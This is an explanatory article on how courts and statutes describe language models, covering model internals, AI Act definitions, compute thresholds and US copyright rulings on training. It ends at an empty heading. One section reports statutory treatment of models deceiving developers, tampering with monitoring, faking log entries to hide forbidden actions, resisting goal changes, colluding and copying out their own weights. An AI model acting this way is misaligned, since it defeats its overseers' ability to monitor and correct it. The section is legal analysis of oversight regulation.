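# How courts and legislatures characterize language models, and why it matters

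## What a language model is, and where legal texts describe one

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of a text and generates text by choosing among them. Companies have built chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around such programs. Judges, legislators and regulators now have to describe language models to settle who is legally responsible for them, and their descriptions differ. In November 2025 a Munich court held that the technology behind ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics. The same month the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model, was not an infringing copy of the photographs its developers had used to train it.

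A lot of money hangs on such descriptions. If a model contains a copy of a book, then everyone who downloads the model copies the book, even if nobody ever asks for the text, as Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, point out. They counted more than a hundred pending copyright suits over generative AI in August 2026. (Lemley, a law professor, has represented the defendants in some of those suits; Cooper is a computer scientist.)

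### From a sentence to a probability

To process an unfinished sentence such as "The dog barked at the", an example from Lemley and Cooper, software first cuts it into tokens, chunks of text that are mostly whole words but can be parts of words or single characters. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a primer for researchers. Every token has a number, and the model works only with the numbers. This is why, until recently, models miscounted the r's in "strawberry", which reached them as one or more tokens instead of separate letters.

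The model itself consists mainly of weights, which are also numbers. Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta released for anyone to download, has about 70 billion of them. To process the sentence, a computer multiplies and adds the numbers for its tokens with the weights, layer after layer, and in each layer the representation of a token takes in information from the tokens before it. The last layer yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that only three continuations were possible and that the model gave "cat" 60 per cent, "stranger" 30 per cent and "moon" 10 per cent. (The figures are invented.)

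Developers set a model's weights by training. A training program takes a real text, hides the next token, and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the model reads "The dog barked at the" and gives "stranger" a probability of 0.30 and "cat" 0.60, the penalty is about 1.20 when the text continues with "stranger" and 0.51 when it continues with "cat". The program shifts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers don't write rules for particular words such as "dog" or "cat". Engineers call this process learning, and lawyers dispute how far courts should rely on that word.

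After this stage, a model only continues text. If asked a question, it may well produce more questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on instructions paired with good answers (about 13,000 pairs for InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI) and then on human rankings of alternative answers. Both steps adjust the weights again to make helpful replies more probable.

Lemley and Cooper argue that a language model's finished weights store information about the training texts, though not as a database does, with each item at an address. In some cases the weights encode a particular text closely enough that the model could reproduce it, which researchers call memorization. But usually nobody, including the engineers at the company that built the model, can identify the weights responsible for a given passage. An expert in court therefore cannot show the judge where a passage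 is stored in the model, and has to argue from what the model produces under test.

Decoding is the procedure that chooses a token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it completes "the dog barks at the" with "cat" every time. Most services instead sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "stranger" comes up in about three runs out of ten. Operators can adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

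| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 60% | 78% | 47% |
| stranger | 30% | 20% | 33% |
| moon | 10% | 2% | 19% |

The model adds the chosen token to the sentence and runs the whole computation again for the next one, until it produces a special token that marks the end.

A language model can give different answers to the same question without having changed, though users commonly assume that it has. The weights are the same in both runs, and the answers differ because the words are sampled at random according to the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word, gives the same output each time in principle, although differences in hardware or numerical precision can change it. Another common mistake is to say that the program "picks the most likely word". In most services, the model ranks the words and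 the decoding procedure may choose one that is not ranked first.

### The model and the service around it

The distinction between weights and decoding is part of the larger distinction between a model and an AI system. Smit (2026), in *Metaphors we judge (AI) by*, compares the trained model to an engine and the system to the whole car, which a driver can steer. He complains that legal writers use "model" and "system" interchangeably, although the difference can matter for liability.

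Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, tried to define exactly where a model ends and the rest of the system begins. They define a model as trained weights plus an architecture, which specifies how the computer applies them. A system is one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. They then classified the components of a chatbot. The operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the temperature setting and any database of documents that the service searches all fall outside the model. Small sets of extra weights that a customer trains and attaches to the model fall inside it. Filters that block certain inputs or outputs are a borderline case, because some are hand-written rules and others are trained models themselves.

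Adding "This is a ghost story." before the sentence about the dog will probably make "moon" more likely and "cat" less likely, without changing any of the model's weights. A company that adds such an instruction has altered the system, while one that trains the model on ghost stories has altered the model. The distinction matters under the EU's AI Act, the main European statute on artificial intelligence, which sets separate duties for providers of high-risk systems and providers of general-purpose models. A firm that modifies a model and puts it on the market may take on the duties of a model provider.

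The Act's drafters did distinguish models from systems. In Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, they wrote that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission applies this to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by calling on other software, and concludes that an agent will typically count as a system because it usually has some interface. Elsewhere the distinction is much less clear. Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms in regulations, standards and academic papers, and 43 of "AI model". Many of the "AI model" definitions describe a model only as part of a system.

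Industry usage is also inconsistent. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but switched to "system card" with GPT-4, and Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filters that belong to the product. Even Lemley and Cooper, who carefully explain the difference between a model and a service, summarize the Munich judgment as finding a copy in ChatGPT, the service, when they are discussing what the model contains. The confusion would matter in a trial. A filter can stop a service from showing a passage that the model has memorized, so a chatbot's failure to reproduce the passage is weak evidence that the weights don't contain it.

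### Where a description appears, and what force it has

Lemley and Cooper cite three terms for what training puts into a model. "Statistical correlations" comes from a brief by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in a suit by music publishers. "Patterns" comes from a judge's opinion in the same suit, and "relationships" from Judge William Alsup's 2025 opinion in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors. Lemley and Cooper find these descriptions correct but very coarse. The brief is one side's argument and binds nobody, but the judges' words may bind or guide others.

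A definition in a statute has the most force, because courts have to apply it even if an engineer would reject it. The AI Act applies only to systems that meet the definition in its Article 3(1), including the requirement that a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Recitals have less force. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the 2026 amendments, explains that they are not binding by themselves, but regulators and judges use them to interpret the articles.

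An agency's guidance carries even less legal weight. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) briefly describe how language models work, saying they "learn to predict the next token in a sentence". The guidelines also warn that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. In a 2025 report, the US Copyright Office took the position that anything contained in a model's weights is a fixed copy. According to Lemley and Cooper, it had no court decision to rely on. A judge may find such a report persuasive or may ignore it.

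Lawyers distinguish a judgment's holding from its dictum. The holding is the court's answer to the question it had to decide, with the reasoning that answer needs. Dictum is any remark the court could have left out without changing the result. It does not bind later courts, though judges and advocates quote it freely. Two US rulings from 2025 show how easily a reader can confuse the two. In *Bartz* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, judges held that training on books was fair use, the US defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent and that courts judge on four factors. The companies had admitted copying the books for training. On Lemley and Cooper's reading, the dispute over training therefore never raised the question of whether the finished weights contain copies, and a sentence on that subject in a ruling about training would be dictum. Both rulings also came from trial courts. A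 US federal trial judge's holding decides the case at hand, but other judges need not follow it unless an appeals court above them adopts the same rule.

The stage of the case matters as much as the rank of the court, because American judges know much more about the technology at some stages than at others. Early on, a defendant can file a motion to dismiss. The judge must then assume that the facts in the complaint are true and decide only whether they would amount to a valid claim. In their suit against Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, a group of artists quoted the company's former chief executive, Emad Mostaque, as saying of the training images that "we squished it down to a 2–4 gigabyte file". A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss does not hear expert evidence about what that involved. In 2025 a New York judge refused to dismiss claims by the *New York Times* that OpenAI's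 and Microsoft's models produced text substantially similar to its articles. The ruling allowed the newspaper to try to prove those claims, but did not find that they were true.

When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true, but not its legal conclusions. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), authors claimed that every output of a model trained on their books was an infringing derivative work. That is a legal conclusion, and the judge dismissed the claim.

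A preliminary injunction is an order made before trial that requires a party to do or stop doing something while the case continues. The judge bases it partly on who seems likely to win. Summary judgment is a decision without a trial, which a judge may give when the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about any fact that matters.

*Bartz* and *Kadrey* were both summary judgment rulings, so they rest on evidence and deserve more credit than a ruling on a complaint. But the courts had only the evidence these parties brought. The judge in *Kadrey* stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little proof of harm to the market for their books, which leaves room for a better-prepared plaintiff to win. A technical statement can also enter the record at this stage because neither side had a reason to contest it.

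### Premise, classification and fiction

Legal texts also contain different kinds of statements about models. Some are technical premises, which describe how a model works and can be true or false. "The weights encode these lyrics closely enough that the model can reproduce them" is a technical premise, and an experiment can support or undermine it. "The weights are a copy of the lyrics" is a legal classification, which places the model in a category to which a statute attaches consequences. Two judges who agreed on every measurement could still disagree about this classification because they read the statute differently. An appeal or an amendment might settle their disagreement, but better experiments would not.

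A legal fiction is a rule that knowingly treats one thing as if it were another. Smit's example is corporate authorship. When an employee writes a manual as part of the job, American copyright law treats the employing company as the author, although everyone involved knows that a person wrote it. The rule puts the rights where the legislature wants them, so the useful objection to such a rule is that it produces bad results, not that companies do not write.

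Smit worries about descriptions that look like fictions but have lost the "as if". People who say that a neural network learns or remembers began with a comparison to the brain, and because most lawyers understand neither brains nor networks, they can come to take the comparison literally, a mistake nobody has made about corporate authors. Lemley and Cooper share some of this concern, but they argue that "memorization" and "compression" have exact technical meanings as well as everyday ones, much as "copy" and "fair use" do in law, and that a court that dismisses them as loose metaphors ignores the facts they describe. Both positions can be right about different sentences. In a judgment, "learns" may be harmless shorthand for the adjustment of weights, or it may be the reason one side won, and a reader can tell which only from the surrounding argument.

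Any legal description of a model raises three questions: what is claimed, what legal result depends on the claim, and what evidence supports it. Sun and colleagues report a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the developers, not the underlying model, on the technical claim that components they had added around the model drew the obscene output from it. The conviction depends on that claim, as does the legal line between the application's developers and whoever made the model. The relevant evidence would be a comparison of the same model's outputs with and without those components.

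## How statutes define artificial intelligence

A company's duties under an AI statute usually depend on whether its software meets a definition in the statute. Legislators have written two kinds of definition. One describes what a system does with its input, and the other compares the system to a mind by naming human abilities that it reproduces. The EU and the United States use the first kind, Japan uses the second, and South Korea's act contains both.

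### Functions and faculties

Many definitions of the first kind go back to one by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies. Its members agreed on it in 2019 and, according to the OECD (2024), approved a revised version in November 2023. *What is AI?*, a post on the OECD's website, shows the exact changes. The members added "content" to the list of outputs, which had included only predictions, recommendations and decisions. They also deleted "human-defined" before "objectives". The OECD cites language models as an example of systems with objectives that nobody spells out. Developers train them to imitate human writing and may not know what objectives are implicit in the texts.

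The US Congress wrote its definition before that revision. In 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), part of the U.S. Code's chapter on the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2022), it defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". A language model fits easily enough, since its developers choose the training objective and it predicts the next token. A model fits less well if it picks up goals from its training texts that nobody chose. Under the same definition, AI systems "perceive real and virtual environments", which for a chatbot would mean receiving a list of token numbers. Developers have little reason to dispute the word "perceive", because the definition applies only to a chapter that organizes federal research and puts no duties on them.

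EU legislators stayed close to the revised OECD text. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, an AI system operates "with varying levels of autonomy", "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers how to generate outputs. Recital 12 calls the capability to infer a key characteristic of AI systems and excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons".

South Korea and Japan both define artificial intelligence by comparison with human abilities. In CSET's translation, South Korea's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) defines it as "the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities", such as learning, reasoning, judgment and understanding language. The act then defines an "AI system" by function, much as the OECD does, but as an "AI-based" system, so this definition also depends on the comparison with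 human abilities. In the government's Japanese Law Translation version, the definition in Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) covers technology that substitutes artificially for "human cognition, inference and judgement".

Under a literal reading of the Korean definition, a judge would have to decide whether a chatbot understands language, a question researchers still dispute. The judge could avoid that question by asking only whether the program does a job that people need such abilities to do. But then a pocket calculator might qualify, since arithmetic also takes intellectual ability. The breadth of Japan's definition has little effect on businesses, because the act only calls for them to cooperate with government measures and contains no penalties.

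### The European Commission's seven elements

The European Commission divides the definition in Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act into seven elements, most of which exclude very little. The first, that the system is machine-based, covers anything that computes, including quantum computers and biological systems with computational capacity. The second, autonomy, excludes only systems that people operate manually throughout. A program that waits for someone to type an input still meets this element if it then produces the output by itself.

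Adaptiveness, the third element, means that a system can change through its own learning while in use. Because the legislators wrote "may", the Commission treats adaptiveness as optional, so a chatbot whose weights stay fixed after release can still be an AI system. The Commission adds that an adapted system may give different results for the same input. Different results would be a poor test of adaptiveness, since sampling alone can produce them.

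The fourth element is that the system has explicit or implicit objectives. The Commission distinguishes these from the system's intended purpose. An office assistant's objective might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with its work. The provider sets the intended purpose through its instructions and sales materials, and that purpose helps determine whether the system counts as high-risk.

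The sixth and seventh elements concern outputs and their influence on physical or virtual environments. The Commission notes that a recommendation becomes a decision when software applies it automatically, as when a recruitment system rejects a candidate without human review. Ordinary payroll software also runs on a machine, pursues an objective and produces outputs that affect people. The definition therefore relies almost entirely on the fifth element, inference, to distinguish AI systems from other software.

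The European Commission gives "infers" in the EU AI Act a broader and more technical meaning than the everyday one. It covers producing outputs from inputs and also building the system, when developers use machine learning or encode human knowledge from which a program draws conclusions. A court could therefore find that a chatbot "infers" without finding that it reasons. Under Recital 12, however, the inference must go beyond "basic data processing" by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling.

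### Four programs

Linear regression is the simplest case. To predict a flat's rent from its floor area, a program finds the straight line that best fits past rents by choosing the slope and starting value that minimize the squared errors. Those two numbers are weights learned from data. The Commission accepts that such methods can infer but places them outside the definition, and takes long-established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. It takes the same view of logistic regression, which turns a similar weighted sum into a probability. The Commission's paragraph on these methods is ambiguous, because it could be read as excluding only systems that speed up or approximate regression.

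In its guidelines on the EU AI Act, the European Commission gives a spam filter trained on emails labelled "spam" or "not spam" as an example of an AI system. Programmers have long built such filters with logistic regression, a method that another paragraph of the guidelines seems to exclude from the definition.

Litigation over whether a spam filter meets the definition is unlikely, because the European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to carry no duties under the EU AI Act. Scoring people's creditworthiness, however, is on the Act's high-risk list. If a lender's logistic regression falls outside the definition, its provider avoids the duties on risk management, documentation and human oversight, and a rejected applicant has no right to an explanation under the Act. A competitor whose neural network makes the same decision would have to comply.

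The European Commission treats traditional chess programs as "classical heuristics", which it excludes from the AI Act's definition of AI. These programs use minimax, a procedure that searches several moves ahead, scores the resulting positions with a formula that a programmer wrote (for example, nine points for a queen and one for a pawn), and picks the move whose worst outcome is best. Yet the Commission lists search methods among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that count as AI, and the OECD presents Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as an AI system with a "prodigious ability to reason" about future moves. The drafters of Recital 12 wanted the EU definition to stay close to the work of international organizations, so the exclusion is hard to defend. The Act imposes no duties on chess programs anyway, but a vendor whose hand-written rules decide welfare claims could use the same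 exclusion to argue that the Act does not apply.

A language model is inside every definition discussed here. The Commission names such models as an example, and the Korean definition mentions language outright.

| Program | Commission guidelines | Korean definition of AI | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Outside, though the text is unclear | Arguably inside, if it replaces human judgment | Duties towards loan applicants, for similar methods |
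| Hand-written chess program | Outside | Probably inside | Nothing for chess, possibly much for rule-based welfare decisions |
| Spam filter | Inside | Probably inside | Very little |
| Language model | Inside | Inside | Transparency duties, and further duties for the largest models |

The Korean answers are interpretations of the act's text, not rulings. They matter because the act lists loan and employment assessments among its "high-impact" uses, which bring extra responsibilities for operators. A simple formula that scores borrowers could therefore count as high-impact AI under the Korean act but fall outside the EU's definition of AI. The act took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The government has so far read the high-impact category narrowly, and Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first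 in world* reported its view that no domestic service yet qualifies.

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the think tank ITIF, proposes narrowing the Korean definition to machine-learning systems with "parameters unknown to the provider or user". That would exclude the chess program and the rent formula. Taken literally, it would also exclude language models, because their developers can look up every weight. ITIF presumably means parameters that nobody can interpret, but the proposed wording doesn't make that clear.

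The law firm Matheson complained in *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition of an "AI system"* that the Commission had not given businesses the certainty they hoped for. The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and promised, when it announced the guidelines, to update them as cases arise.

### Counting operations

The heaviest duties apply to a small group of very capable models. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, and the standard changes with every new release. Legislators have therefore used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy.

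Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token of training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and exceeds the threshold, at nearly 4 × 10^25 operations. Neither would be a "frontier model" in California. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI statute, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning.

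New York's legislators adopted the same figure, 10^26 operations. The first version of their RAISE Act also required a training cost above $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the cost test and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Both states impose the fullest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must still publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents.

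Compute is a reasonable proxy partly because models trained with more of it have tended to predict text better and do better on many other tasks. It is also practical. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the threshold every year, considering whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. A count of operations meets all three criteria better than an evaluation of dangerous abilities, which a developer can run only once a model exists. A high threshold also spares small companies, which was one of the legislature's stated aims.

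The main objection is that the link between compute and ability keeps shifting. Engineers find ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which passes on much of its ability cheaply. Newer models also gain ability by doing more computation while they answer, which a count of training operations leaves out. California's legislators conceded part of this in their findings, where they wrote that models behind the frontier may pose "significant catastrophic risk" in future. The proxy also errs the other way, since a badly run project can use 10^26 operations and produce a mediocre model. South Korea guards against that by requiring more than compute. Its frontier duties apply only if a model also represents the state of the art, according to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. (The law firm gives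 the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", which would be a speed. The test is a total.)

These objections matter most where the threshold is rigid. In the EU, a provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold. California's department can only recommend a new definition to the legislature, and its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. Until the legislature acts, SB 53 imposes no duties for a capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

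### Models that deceive or escape control

The California statute, SB 53, also implies that models may deceive their developers. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include a model using "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This is reportable even if nobody is hurt, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. SB 53 defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Developers must also report losing control of a model if this causes death or injury. New York's legislators copied both clauses.

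A California developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. In New York the limit is 72 hours after the developer establishes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also assess the risk that a model will get around oversight while the company uses it internally, and normally send the state a summary every three months. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

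The legislators wrote of "concern" that advanced systems "could" have capabilities that lead to loss of control, but they did not find that any model had deceived its developer. The claim that models can have such capabilities is well supported, since researchers have got models to mislead overseers and tamper with monitoring in staged experiments. The incident reports, which exclude staged tests, should provide evidence of how often models do this unprompted.

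SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques." The phrase can describe behavior alone, such as producing false log entries that keep a monitor from noticing a forbidden action, without implying that the model meant to mislead. Another clause is harder to read as describing only behavior. Under it, a catastrophic risk can arise from conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". This resembles a legal fiction, since a judge has to imagine a person in the model's place. But murder and theft depend on what the person intended, and the statute does not specify which intentions to attribute to the imagined human. These provisions do not commit the legislators to the view that models are conscious, a view some other states have expressly rejected by statute.

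The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" only by its harm, such as a death or serious damage to property. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 covers deception. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they meet the Act's duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess loss of control as a systemic risk. They must also consider a model's "propensities", or behavioral tendencies, which include resisting changes to its goals, seeking power and colluding with other models. Signatories have five days to report a serious security breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights.

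The EU's 2026 amendments, the Digital Omnibus, did not change the basic definitions. They entered into force on July 27, and none of the eleven changes listed in the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* touches Article 3(1) or the compute threshold. Duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring now start on December 2, 2027, so whether logistic regression counts as AI will not affect lenders until then. The legislators did narrow one related term. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that AI in a regulated product, such as a machine, does not serve a safety function merely by being there if its provider intends it only for convenience or efficiency. Duties on general-purpose models continue. The Commission's AI Office can now demand information from the models' providers, run its own evaluations and impose fines, with periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for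 each day that a breach continues.

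## Whether training is like human learning

Many defenders of AI companies argue that developers may train a model on books for the same reason that people may read them. President Donald Trump made the argument in a July 2025 speech quoted by Smit. People can learn from an article they have read, he said, so "we have to allow AI to use that pool of knowledge". Set out in steps, the argument runs:

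1. A person may read a book and use what they absorb, without a licence.
2. Training a model is like reading in every respect that matters to copyright.
3. So a developer may train a model on a book without a licence.

Few people dispute the claim about readers, but the reason it is true complicates the comparison with training. Copyright gives authors control over copying and certain other acts, but not over reading. Training begins with copying, so anyone who says that training is like reading must explain why the copying doesn't matter.

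In the United States, developers defend themselves by claiming fair use. Judges consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. When judging the purpose, they mainly ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it does something new instead of replacing the original.

### Judge Alsup's schoolchildren

Judge William Alsup relied twice on the comparison to human learning in *Order on Fair Use* (N.D. Cal., June 23, 2025), his ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and it later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. For training, its engineers made working copies of selected books, removed headers and page numbers, converted the text into tokens, and copied the tokens repeatedly. Anthropic admitted that it could not practically estimate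 the number of copies.

The authors introduced the comparison, arguing that training was like teaching a person to read and write and that they could therefore refuse permission for it. Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that authors can charge for access to a book, but that making people pay each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it would be "unthinkable". He held that training was "quintessentially transformative" and likened the models to a reader who hopes to become a writer.

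Alsup made the comparison again when he considered the market. The authors predicted that models would produce a flood of books competing with theirs. Alsup assumed they were right, but held that copyright law does not count this as harm. He said their complaint was no different from a complaint that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works".

Several of Alsup's other reasons have nothing to do with learning. Filters stood between the models and the public, and the authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached a user. He considered copying whole books reasonable because a model needs billions of words. In his view, the Copyright Act also does not entitle authors to the fees they might earn by licensing books for training.

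Alsup treated the library of pirated books as a separate use and held that it was not fair. Anthropic had planned to keep the books "forever", including those it had decided not to use for training, so it could not use the training to excuse the piracy. He also doubted that anyone could justify pirating a book they could have bought, even for immediate training, but he said he did not need that rule to decide the case, so the remark is dictum. He allowed Anthropic to scan the books it had bought, because each digital copy replaced a printed one.

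This part of the ruling is consistent with the argument from learning, since a student who may learn from a textbook still may not steal it. Anthropic's lawyer had conceded this at the hearing. The company later settled for $1.5 billion. According to Smit, the settlement mainly concerned the pirated library, so the sum is weak evidence of what a court might award for training.

### Judge Chhabria and the diluted market

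Two days later Judge Vincent Chhabria, also of the Northern District of California, called the schoolchildren comparison "inapt". He was ruling on a suit by thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, against Meta, which had trained its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. In his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), he objected that one person could use such a product to generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity, while teaching children to write has no comparable effect on the market.

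Chhabria also had to address a version of the comparison that hurt Meta. A group of law professors supporting the authors argued that if training is like human reading, it has the same purpose and so is not transformative. They pointed out that people who copy books to gain knowledge have never had a fair-use defence on that ground alone.

Chhabria rejected this too, citing two differences. Predicting hidden words billions or trillions of times is "not how a human reads a book". Meta was also building a tool that anyone could use, whereas a professor who copies a book for a student helps only that student.

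The tool's availability to everyone favored Meta on the purpose of the use but could weigh against it on market harm. Millions of people writing with a model can produce more creative work, but they can also flood the market with it. Chhabria found the training "highly transformative" without relying on the comparison to human learning.

The authors' two main theories of market harm failed. They feared that Llama would reproduce their books, but neither side's expert could get it to produce more than 50 tokens from any of them, even with prompts designed for the purpose. They also wanted compensation for lost licensing fees. Chhabria considered that argument circular, because every copyright owner loses a possible fee when someone makes fair use of a work, and counting that fee as harm would defeat every fair use defence.

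Chhabria thought a different theory, market dilution, would often succeed. Suppose a reader buys a romance novel written with a language model instead of one by a human author. The new novel may copy nothing that copyright protects, but the author has still lost a sale, and if authors lose enough sales, fewer people will write. He thought Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson would probably keep its readers while lesser-known biographies lost theirs, and that a flood of machine-written mysteries might stop "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed.

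He would measure dilution by comparing the actual market with one in which developers had trained their models without copyrighted books. A model trained only on books whose copyright has expired might also write passable novels, and authors could not blame the copying for that part of the competition.

The thirteen authors had not mentioned dilution in their complaint and offered almost no evidence of it. They did not show that Llama could write whole books, that those books would compete with theirs, or that training on copyrighted works made the competition worse. Meta's expert found no discernible effect on their sales shortly after the release of Llama 3. Chhabria ruled for Meta but predicted that in most cases companies would need permission to train on protected works. The prediction did not affect the result, and he stressed that the ruling bound only the thirteen authors.

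Meta argued that only infringing outputs should count as market harm. Chhabria replied that a book can take another book's sales without copying it. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) questions this harm on factual grounds, arguing that AI had so far tended to help people create rather than replace them. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and sales figures could test that claim, but they couldn't show whether Congress meant to protect authors from this kind of competition. Alsup answered that question by comparing training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write.

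### The search engine trained on headnotes

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a startup that had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's database of court decisions. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the ruling as the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in a decision, and link each one to the passage it summarizes.

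Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, described how ROSS used Westlaw's headnotes. ROSS's program was meant to answer plain-English questions with passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which are free of copyright. To train it, ROSS hired a company that wrote about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. ROSS therefore benefited from the Westlaw editors' wording and from their judgment about which passage answers which question. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, found that the memos had copied 2,243 headnotes, and ROSS did not dispute the copying on appeal.

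ROSS's brief called the use "spectacularly transformative", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025). Alsup had used nearly the same phrase about Anthropic's training three months earlier. At the hearing, ROSS's lawyer warned that Bibas's ruling "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution" (Third Circuit transcript, 2026).

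Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The questions were whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether ROSS's use of them was fair. She held that the headnotes had the necessary "creative spark" and that ROSS had used them for a highly similar purpose, hoping to compete directly with Westlaw. ROSS had advertised its product against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

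None of these reasons depends on a theory of learning, although the court did write that the program "had to learn" which passages answered a question, and explained machine learning in a footnote as getting better at recognizing patterns in examples. Even if ROSS's program had learned exactly as a law student does, ROSS would still have copied a competitor's headnotes to build a substitute for the competitor's product. The court used "learn" as shorthand for adjusting a program, and a different verb would not have changed the result.

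The court also noted that ROSS's AI was not generative, because it returned existing passages rather than writing new ones. Bibas had made the same reservation in 2025. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, found the distinction unclear because Bibas had not explained why it should matter whether a program writes new text, or how ROSS's tool differed from plagiarism detectors and digitized libraries, which courts had found to be fair use.

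Competition explains those results better. A plagiarism detector doesn't replace the student essays it stores, but ROSS meant to replace Westlaw. If competition is what matters, a generative service trained on headnotes in order to sell rival headnotes could be in the same position as ROSS.

Alsup had already relied on the distinction in declining to follow Bibas's ruling in *Bartz*. He thought Claude was more like a tool that answers legal prompts with new legal writing. Thomson Reuters didn't ask for a broad ruling either. According to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*, the company wrote in its brief that "This is not a generative AI case" and accepted that copying for AI may sometimes be fair.

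The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). On the other side, Authors Alliance argued in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court did fair use a disservice and misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Copyright lawyers expected pending AI suits to test the ruling's reach almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The decision binds federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in California, where authors sued Anthropic and Meta.

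### Copying, scale and substitution

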